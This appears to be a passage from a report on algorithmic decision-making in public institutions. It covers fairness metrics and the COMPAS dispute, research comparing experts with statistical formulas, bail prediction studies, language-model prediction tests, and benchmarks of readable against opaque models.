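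Limiting the number of criteria can make group membership even more attractive as a criterion. The paper gives an example in which success requires at least two of three features. Suppose members of the advantaged group have each feature 90 percent of the time and members of the other group 10 percent. If a programme can accept half the applicants and use only one fact about them, choosing by any single feature gives a success rate of 91 percent. Choosing by group gives 97 percent, even though group membership has no effect of its own on success.

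The proofs of the two main results rely on the strict version of disadvantage, and the paper leaves open how far that condition could be relaxed. A gap between the groups' averages alone is not enough. In the paper's example, one group averages 0.182 and the other 0.174, but a rule that drops one of the two features and adds group membership favours the group with the lower average, whatever the value of the remaining feature. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

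The model also assumes that the rule gives each cell its true average, which people who write a rule from experience usually don't know. With a points list, the success rate among people with a given total also may not match the score, and the paper leaves scores of this kind as an open question. If an office measured the success rate at each total and ranked people by that rate, a more general version of the theorem would apply.

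### When leaving information out helps

Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the decision-maker knows what to predict. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that using less information can be better when the prediction target is only a proxy for the outcome that matters.

Suppose two people each have two past arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for one in two offences, and the other where they make an arrest for one in five. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten, so the second is more likely to offend again. But a model that predicts arrests will give the first person the higher score if it knows the neighbourhood, because police there will keep making arrests for a larger share of offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood gives a better estimate of behaviour. Zanger-Tishler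 and colleagues prove for a broad class of models that a feature should be left out if its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs when the other features are held fixed.

They found the same pattern in health data, where the model predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. Removing demographic details and past costs cut the predictors from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients with serious needs and enrolled more Black patients. A model with 128 predictors is still far too large to read, so the benefit came from choosing what to leave out, not from simplicity. That choice also depends on how a feature relates to the true outcome, which is usually missing from the data. Someone who knows how police or hospitals work has to judge that relationship, which is an argument for having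 people choose the criteria.

Short rules also limit the hidden use of proxies. Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that removing protected characteristics from a model's data rarely protects those groups, because other information takes their place. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expect a model to find less intuitive proxies if developers remove the obvious ones too. In the training example, a model that lacks x but has postcodes, first names and a hundred other details could infer most people's group and move its estimates towards 82 and 66 percent. A qualified member of B would then do better under the crude rule's 74 percent. A three-line rule can also contain a proxy, but a reviewer has only three lines to check.

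In practice, institutions choose rules for their own reasons, and a regulator may want something different from a bank. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analysed this conflict and tested their conclusions with a model trained on the credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 features. A lender free to use the complex model would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced that gap by only 1.0 percentage point and made the predictions considerably worse. When the lender could keep the complex model but had to pass an audit aimed at the features most related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero and the predictions remained good.

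This is evidence against simple rules as a remedy for unequal lending, but it assumes that the regulator has data on borrowers' groups and can reject a model. Blattner and colleagues also find that a simple rule can be the better choice when the two sides' aims differ greatly, or when simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly. Simplicity often has little effect on accuracy when outcomes are very noisy.

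### Fairness measures and why they conflict

To find out whether any of these routes has harmed a group, an office needs a measure of fairness. The common ones are:

- **Calibration:** among people with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in each group.
- **Predictive parity:** a flag is right equally often in each group.
- **Error rate balance:** the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups.
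- **Statistical parity:** the office flags the same share of each group. When the decision is a benefit such as a job, Goyal and colleagues note, US law treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.
- **Equal false positive shares:** Amsterdam's choice, which divides the people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group.

These measures conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, or in other words when the groups have different base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short formula. If p is the base rate and v is the share of flags that are right, then

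false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If v and the false negative rate are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be marked high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the score satisfied predictive parity, and both claims were correct. In the data, which came from one county, the base rate of reoffending was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The table uses those two rates with invented decisions and gives the figure for Black defendants first in each cell.

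| What the decisions equalise | Share flagged | Flags that are right | False negative rate | False positive rate | False positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity and false negative rate | 51% / 39% | 60% / 60% | 40% / 40% | 42% / 26% | 20% / 16% |
| Both error rates | 45% / 42% | 68% / 56% | 40% / 40% | 30% / 30% | 15% / 18% |
| Share flagged and predictive parity | 45% / 45% | 60% / 60% | 47% / 31% | 37% / 30% | 18% / 18% |

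The choice of measure can change which group seems worse off. When both error rates are equal across groups, white defendants have the higher false positive share, because a larger proportion of them did not reoffend and so could be wrongly flagged.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. It considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features predict the outcome perfectly. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two cases.

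Neither result depends on how the decisions are made. Chouldechova's formula is arithmetic on counts of right and wrong flags, so it applies to a judge's rulings, a three-line rule and 500 decision trees. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their theorem covers human decision-makers. An office that drops a model because its false positive rates are unequal can choose a rule that equalises both error rates, but that rule's flags will be right more often in one group than in the other. The caseworkers' earlier decisions probably had the same conflict, even if nobody measured it.

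The base rates come from arrest records. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing. Error rates that are equal when measured against arrests may then be unequal when measured against what people did.

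## Comparisons of experts with formulas, from 1954 to today

Caseworkers, judges and doctors were making predictions about people long before models existed, so the accuracy of a rule or a model has to be compared with theirs. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas. Researchers have since published more than a hundred more.

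### Meehl's design

Meehl distinguished the information used to make a prediction from the method of combining it. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impression of a patient, and an expert can use a test score. In a fair test, an expert using judgment and a formula using fixed steps predict the same cases from the same information, and the researcher counts how often each is right. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl applied this comparison only to questions with a short list of possible answers and to information that a machine could process. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

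*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes three early studies that compared experts with formulas. In one of them, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and type of offence, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

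In 1941 Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. She set the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier research and not on her own patients' outcomes. The scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes occurred for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for about 45 percent. Many of the items were psychiatrists' ratings, so the staff's observations were useful even though their forecasts were poor.

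Two years later, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from a test score and school grades. The counsellors had the same information, plus several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

### What the reviews found

In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published the largest review, which covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects from diagnosis to parole violations and business failure. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It clearly did better in 63 studies, the two methods roughly tied in 65, and the experts clearly did better in 8. A clear difference meant one at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. The experts had more information than the formula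 in most of the studies, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little difference.

Almost half of these results are ties, so the review does not show that formulas usually beat experts by a wide margin. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

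Later reviews mostly agree. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) combined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. According to Recht, 52 percent of the 48 results from the most rigorous studies favoured the statistical method, 38 percent were ties and 10 percent favoured the clinicians. In 2013, Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap in hiring and university admissions. Predictions made by formula from applicants' information had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' overall judgments.

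Formulas have a weaker record in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in 9 of those 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons and raised fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. It missed fewer cases in the other 2 comparisons, but raised more false alarms in both.

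Sanders and colleagues think many of the differences came from where each side set its cut-off. A cautious doctor misses fewer cases but orders more unnecessary tests. The older reviews usually combined both errors into one accuracy figure, which hides this trade-off. Doctors may also be better forecasters than parole boards because a test often shows within days whether they were right.

### Hand-written and fitted formulas in one category

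In the reviews, "mechanical" covers everything from a single cut-off, sometimes chosen arbitrarily, to regression and early artificial intelligence programs. By this report's definitions, Burgess and Wittman tested hand-written rules and Sarbin tested a fitted one, but the reviews class all three as mechanical.

In the pooled results, a fixed procedure usually does at least as well as a person who weighs each case afresh. But the reviews' main comparison doesn't apply to an office that wants to replace a learned model with rules, because both the model and the rules are fixed procedures.

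The reviews contain little evidence on whether to fit a formula's weights to past cases, but what there is favours fitting. Grove and Meehl report that weighted formulas such as regression gave the best results and simple unweighted sums did worse. This evidence is weak because the types of formula were mostly tested in different studies, with different outcomes to predict. Unweighted sums can also predict better than weighted formulas when there are few past cases to fit the weights to.

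Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic with no existing formula that works for its patients should pool its own experts' opinions into a written procedure. They predicted that the procedure would do at least as well as the staff did unaided. Goldberg's formulas, which imitated psychologists and usually beat them, make this plausible. The prediction gives an office a reason to replace discretion with a hand-written rule, but it doesn't justify giving up a model that works.

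### Objections to the comparisons

The best-known objection comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the formula. Clinicians argue that their patients often have some equivalent of a broken leg, which a formula built from common facts leaves out.

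Grove and Meehl argue that if clinicians usually overrode formulas for good reasons, they would be more accurate than the formulas overall, and in most studies they aren't. Suppose a formula is right for 70 of 100 patients and a clinician for 66, and they disagree on 20. They score the same on the other 80, so the formula is right in 12 of the disagreements and the clinician in 8.

That reply shows that disagreeing with the formula doesn't improve accuracy on average, but some kinds of disagreement might still help. The clinician in the example might have been right about five real broken legs but only three of the other 15 cases, having weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility. They advise clinicians to override a formula only on very clear grounds, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question.

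More recent research suggests that some judges can tell when to override an algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could override an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct.

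So private information can help, even though the experts in Grove's review gained little from having more of it. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that an institution needs to know whether its experts can improve the predictions of the best algorithm it could realistically use, and that asking which performs better on average is often the wrong question. Experts might improve an algorithm's predictions even if they would do worse than the algorithm on their own.

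The sample of studies may also be skewed. Researchers are more likely to build a formula where they expect it to work, and Grove's team included only work in English. The team also left out studies that reported no significant difference without giving figures, so the true share of ties is probably higher. Still, experts would need to have won a great many unpublished comparisons to reverse the count of 63 to 8 in favor of formulas.

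The experts in these comparisons might also have been weak. Grove's review included people with no experience, but experienced and highly trained people did little better against the formulas. It is also hard to identify the best experts in advance. In *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026), six surgeons predicted which of 30 patients would benefit from sinus surgery. Their majority vote was no more accurate than the best individual surgeons, probably because the surgeons tended to make the same mistakes. But with only 30 patients, luck could explain part of the best surgeons' lead.

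Recht accepts the results but argues that the contest is rigged in favor of statistics. Suppose 30 percent of people with identical records reoffend. If forecasters see only the records and are scored by average squared error, the best forecast for each of these people is 30 percent. A table of past rates will come close to that as long as the future resembles the past. When predictions are scored by averages, statistics should therefore win almost by definition. Recht objects that a doctor or judge may owe the individual something that an average does not measure.

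This argument supports only rules built from past outcomes. Recht gives the income threshold for a tax credit as an example of a rule that is mechanical but not statistical. The proof does not guarantee that a risk score somebody wrote from experience will be close to the true rates.

Good predictions also don't guarantee good decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) objects that the psychologists mostly tested yes-or-no predictions and seldom checked stated probabilities. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the risk is 5 or 40 percent, but a yes-or-no prediction would be "no" in either case.

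### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first post bail, which many cannot afford. Bail decisions have become the main modern test of experts against algorithms because they depend heavily on a prediction and courts keep large records.

However, the records show whether released defendants came back to court but not whether jailed defendants would have, a problem called selective labels. Researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records, but only by assuming that the judge knew nothing else relevant to their risk. If the judge jailed a man because he announced in court that he would leave the state, his risk was higher than his record suggests, and an algorithm that recommended releasing him would look better than it should.

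Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. An algorithm then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 had missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. All of these outcomes are known, and random assignment makes the two judges' defendants comparable.

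This works only when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judges did. For defendants whom even those judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested. Judges might also have aims the algorithm ignored. The researchers chose to study bail decisions partly because the law in their setting told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

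In simulations by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, an algorithm made up of many decision trees could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing court. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The 2017 working-paper version reported similar results in national data.

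According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They gave too much weight to the current charge and were lenient with risky defendants who faced a minor one. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Goldberg's models of psychologists had, because it applied the same policy more consistently.

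Other studies limit how far these results extend. Rambachan, using the same data, estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred clearly improved outcomes, but replacing every decision did not. Using data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following a nine-factor points score would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges working alone did.

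### A bail score with two criteria

Judges may already use short rules without writing them down. In Dhami and Ayton's 2001 study of British bail decisions, a two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that whether a simple rule would do better than the judges' discretion is a separate question.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, tested a simple rule on 165,000 nonviolent-offence cases from a large American city. To build it, they chose two facts already known to predict missed court dates, fitted a regression, scaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers.

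| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

If judges released everyone who scored below 10.5, they would release 84 percent of defendants instead of 69 percent. The share who missed court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. At every cut-off, the score did almost exactly as well as an opaque model that used 64 features.

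Jung and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to people whom the judges did not release, so they checked how much hidden information could change their estimates. They imagined an unrecorded trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimates by half a percentage point, and a trait that tripled the odds changed them by about one point. The estimate also stayed between 12 and 14 percent whichever judge's cases they used.

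This is good evidence that a readable rule can match an opaque one and improve on discretion. But Jung's score is a readable learned model, because its points came from data. Most officials could guess that risk falls with age and rises with missed court dates, but they would be less likely to guess how many missed dates should count as much as being 20.

A score that people can read is also easy to object to. A 22-year-old who has missed court once gets 12 points and has to post bail, while a 55-year-old who has missed court four times gets 10 and is released without it. The scores may be accurate about their risks, but a court would have to defend that difference in public.

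The same method worked less well on 22 public datasets on subjects from credit to tumours. Jung and colleagues measured each method's AUC, which is how often it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Simple scores with up to five features averaged 0.87, about the same as regression on all the features, while the opaque model averaged 0.92.

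They also worked out how much simplification should cost. If scores follow a normal distribution within each class and simplifying adds random noise to them, then

new AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old AUC) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class. An AUC of 0.75 falls to 0.73 when γ is a quarter and to 0.68 when it is 1. A rough version of a good score can therefore lose little, provided that the rounding and the missing features don't swamp the original differences.

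### COMPAS, laypeople and a checklist

A widely reported experiment in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) seemed to show that COMPAS, the commercial risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, was no better than untrained people. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A linear formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions nearly matched COMPAS, which the paper described as having 137 features.

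The developer, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the figure of 137 was misleading because most of those items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. That makes the contrast between 2 and 137 much less striking, but it doesn't explain why the longer questionnaire was hardly any more accurate.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues argued that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only five relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. Nearly half of the defendants were arrested again, so participants who assumed that reoffending was common did little harm to their accuracy.

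Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. They got the same result in the original setting, where people were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11 percent of the defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent and people without it 60 percent. But predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been just as accurate as COMPAS. The participants knew the base rate but still overestimated the risk.

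Ranking is a better test when the outcome is rare. Lin and colleagues tested ranking on two groups of offenders whom officials had assessed with the LSI-R, a checklist of factors such as criminal history, work and drug use. Participants read a description based on ten parts of the checklist, and a regression used the same information. The table shows what share of the reoffenders each method placed in the riskier half of the group. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

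| Group | Laypeople without feedback | LSI-R checklist | Fitted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,954 people on probation, 9% reimprisoned | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| 311 people under supervision, 29% rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |

This comes close to the comparison that the older reviews lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the designers of tools like the LSI-R based their form on theory and earlier research, so the checklist resembles a hand-written rule. On probation cases, replacing people's overall impressions with the checklist gained 16 percentage points, and fitting weights to local outcomes gained another 6. In the smaller group, the gains were 5 and 4 points. The regression had the advantage of local data, and the people were online workers, not probation officers. Scientific American reported at the time that Dressel and Farid's side disputed the new findings.

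### Comparisons that include language models

A language model can predict from a written description without any training on an institution's own cases. Its workings are as opaque as those of any large model, but using it resembles asking an expert for an opinion.

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues tested three language models, including GPT-4o, on the same 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid had used. The best nearly matched COMPAS, but only when given the defendant's race. All three predicted too much reoffending, and their answers agreed more with the laypeople's than with COMPAS's. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a fitted regression identified heart disease with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for a GPT model and 60 percent for Gemini. Both language models caught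 93 percent of the patients who had the disease, but about four in ten people they flagged did not have it.

Overestimating risk is partly a calibration problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' stated probabilities were often wrong even when the models ranked cases well. An institution with records of past outcomes could correct these probabilities, as feedback partly corrected the estimates of Lin's participants.

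Newer language models do better but have not replaced fitted models. *VRLLM* (2026) tested several generations on a company's private classification task and found steady improvement, with GPT-6 Astra well ahead of earlier models. But none caught any positive cases at the test's strict false positive limit, and the company still needed a model trained on its own data. This was partly because the scores were coarse. GPT-6 Astra gave only 266 different scores to 10,000 cases, which makes it hard to single out the few most certain ones.

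Researchers can also turn a language model's opinions into a formula, as Goldberg did with psychologists' opinions. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) asked models for the stroke risk of simulated patients and fitted a linear formula to the answers. On real British patients, the formula based on GPT-4 ranked risks as well as the revised Framingham stroke score, an established medical tool, scoring 0.711 against 0.712 on a measure similar to the AUC. Its weights came from the model's general medical knowledge and were not fitted to those patients. Stroke suits this method because doctors have studied its causes for decades. There may be no comparable body of knowledge about errors in one city's benefit claims.

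Analysts also ask language models to write prediction code, which brings back the problem of the missing outcomes. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models on records from child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past help had changed the outcomes. A child may look low-risk in the records only because social workers stepped in. One remedy is to train on people who did not receive the help, much as Jung and colleagues fitted their score only to defendants whom judges had released.

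Without a hint, the newest models wrote code that accounted for how earlier decisions had shaped the records in 23 percent of child-welfare answers, 2 percent of healthcare answers and 78 percent of employment answers. In 57 percent of the child-welfare answers, the models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not solve it in the code. When the request described the intervention and how the institution would use the predictions, the same models almost always got it right. An analyst therefore has to know how earlier decisions shaped the records before asking for the code.

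## Benchmarks of readable against opaque models

An office that gives up an opaque model can fit a readable model to the same records instead of going back to rules that its staff write from experience. To find out how much accuracy the office would lose, researchers run benchmarks in which they train many methods on the same datasets and count each method's errors on cases they held back from training.

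### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

As a compromise, many institutions keep the opaque model and add a second, simpler model to explain its predictions. Rudin objects that some of these explanations must be wrong, since an explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it. If the two models agree on 90 percent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

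An explanation can also match the prediction but give the wrong reason. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Both correlate with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions from race, and defendants would be told that race was the reason. In Rudin's view, ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's figures on false positives, which it got by counting how often COMPAS's predictions were wrong.

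For images, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction most. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so a user can see which areas the network relied on but not how it used them to reach either label.

Much greater accuracy might justify using an opaque model, but Rudin argues that opaque models usually don't have this advantage when the data are a table with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the results exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable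 model, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize. Both examples come from an advocate's own projects, so they show that readable models can match opaque ones, but not that they usually do.

Rudin also points out that longer forms are more likely to contain typing errors. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 fields has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with five fields has a 5 percent chance. Rudin was discussing COMPAS, where the argument is weaker because, according to equivant, most of the questionnaire does not affect the risk score. But any short rule, including a hand-written one, gives staff fewer chances to make a typing error.

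### A points score, a rule list and a sum of curves

Rudin and Berk Ustun developed RiskSLIM, a program that builds points-based scores from data. One of its scores estimates the chance that someone will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets one point each for two or more prior arrests, a longer arrest record, an arrest under a local ordinance and being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over.

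| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The percentages follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A 22-year-old with two ordinary prior arrests scores 2, and a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0.

RiskSLIM searches for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that minimize prediction error plus a penalty for each item used. This is much harder than fitting a regression and rounding its weights. Rudin says rounding tends to produce inaccurate scores, although Jung and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by rounding their two-factor bail score. Writing such a score by hand can be even harder. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items for a questionnaire on adult attention deficit disorder before turning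 to RiskSLIM.

CORELS is a program that produces rule lists. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

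Like RiskSLIM, CORELS adds a penalty to the prediction error, in this case for each rule in the list. With a penalty of 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that raises accuracy on the training cases by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard large groups of lists that can't be the best. For the Florida data, it found the best list in under a minute. That list is best only for the training cases and the chosen penalty, so another might do better on new cases.

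This list is about as accurate as COMPAS. But Rudin explains that experts designed COMPAS and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. COMPAS is therefore closer to a secret hand-written rule than to a complex learned model, so we can learn little from this comparison about what a complex model could do.

The list's objectionable predictions are easy to see. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

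An explainable boosting machine, the type of model that Amsterdam used, adds up curves:

score = baseline + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + … + terms for some pairs of features

Each f is a graph that gives the contribution of every possible value of one feature. The program builds the graphs through boosting, which adds many small corrections, each aimed at the remaining errors. Suppose the invented city's model has a baseline of −3.0, and a claim gets +1.1 for a recent change in income, +0.4 for a missing document and −0.5 for a long time at one address. The total is −2.0, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts to a risk of 12 percent. Unlike a simple points score, a graph for age can rise up to a certain age and then fall.

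Whether such a model is readable depends on the test of readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that people can work through as a whole, such as small decision trees, from models whose parts people can inspect one at a time, such as explainable boosting machines. Selbst and Barocas's test, whether a person can work through the procedure in their head, is closer to the first. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues similarly object that a doctor at a bedside can't look up values on a dozen graphs and add decimals without a computer.

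### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was more accurate than a program that produced rules. But AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the program produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

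The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger for pneumonia patients, so hospitals admitted those with asthma at once and often sent them to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The rule accurately described the records, but using it for admissions would have been dangerous. Doctors who followed it would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that was keeping them alive. The child-welfare records that Zhang and Coston used have the same flaw. Caruana reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and that it could contain other harmful patterns that the rule program had missed.

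Years later, researchers fitted additive models to the pneumonia data. Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that such models are often as accurate as fully complex ones, and that developers can find and remove bad patterns in them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also seemed to lower the risk. The fitted curves showed risk jumping at round-number ages, which Caruana attributes to human habits and policies rather than biology. The age curve was also wrong above 100, which the developers could fix by requiring that risk never fall with age.

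A developer can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero, or to a positive value that doctors choose, and leaving the other curves alone. That part of the learned model then becomes a hand-written rule. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model would be less safe, because a related feature such as lung medication could carry the same pattern. Developers can't learn the right value for the asthma term from data, because measuring it would require unethically withholding treatment. The safer model would also predict deaths slightly less well on a benchmark, because the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients.

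A rule written by the doctors would have treated asthma, and probably heart disease, as a danger from the start, but they would have had to guess how much each factor should count. Their rule would also have been wrong for some purposes. Caruana considers the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get. A hand-written rule also would not have shown how well patients with asthma did when they got prompt intensive treatment, which might be worth knowing for other patients too.

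People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what everyone believed. They would be less likely to question a false pattern that agreed with their expectations.

### Two recent benchmarks

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every method, with 68,500 model runs in all, or about 245 per method per dataset. They found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability.

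This is direct evidence for replacing an opaque model with a readable one, because both kinds were tested on the same data. It is consistent with Räz's result for Swiss jobseekers. But "no strict trade-off" means an opaque model could still perform better on some datasets, so an office would have to compare the two kinds on its own records. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones were.

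Billa and colleagues used far more datasets: 137 for predicting a number and 79 for answering a yes-or-no question. They tested nine methods on the number datasets and seven on the yes-or-no datasets, with up to 50 tuning attempts for each method. Explainable boosting machines ranked first for predicting numbers, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. For yes-or-no questions, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, a simple probability method called naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results were hard to tell apart.

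Billa and colleagues included no opaque models in their benchmark, so it can help an office choose among readable methods but can't show what the office would lose by giving up an opaque one.

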